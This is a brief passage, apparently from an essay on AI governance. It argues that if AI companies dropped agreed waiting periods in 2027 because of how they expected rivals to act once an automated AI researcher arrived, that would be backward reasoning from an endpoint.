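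The reasons companies give, in public or to evaluators, would be better evidence. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If companies had agreed on waiting periods but began to drop them in 2027 without any breach, citing how they expected rivals to act after March 2028, they would be reasoning backward from the end.
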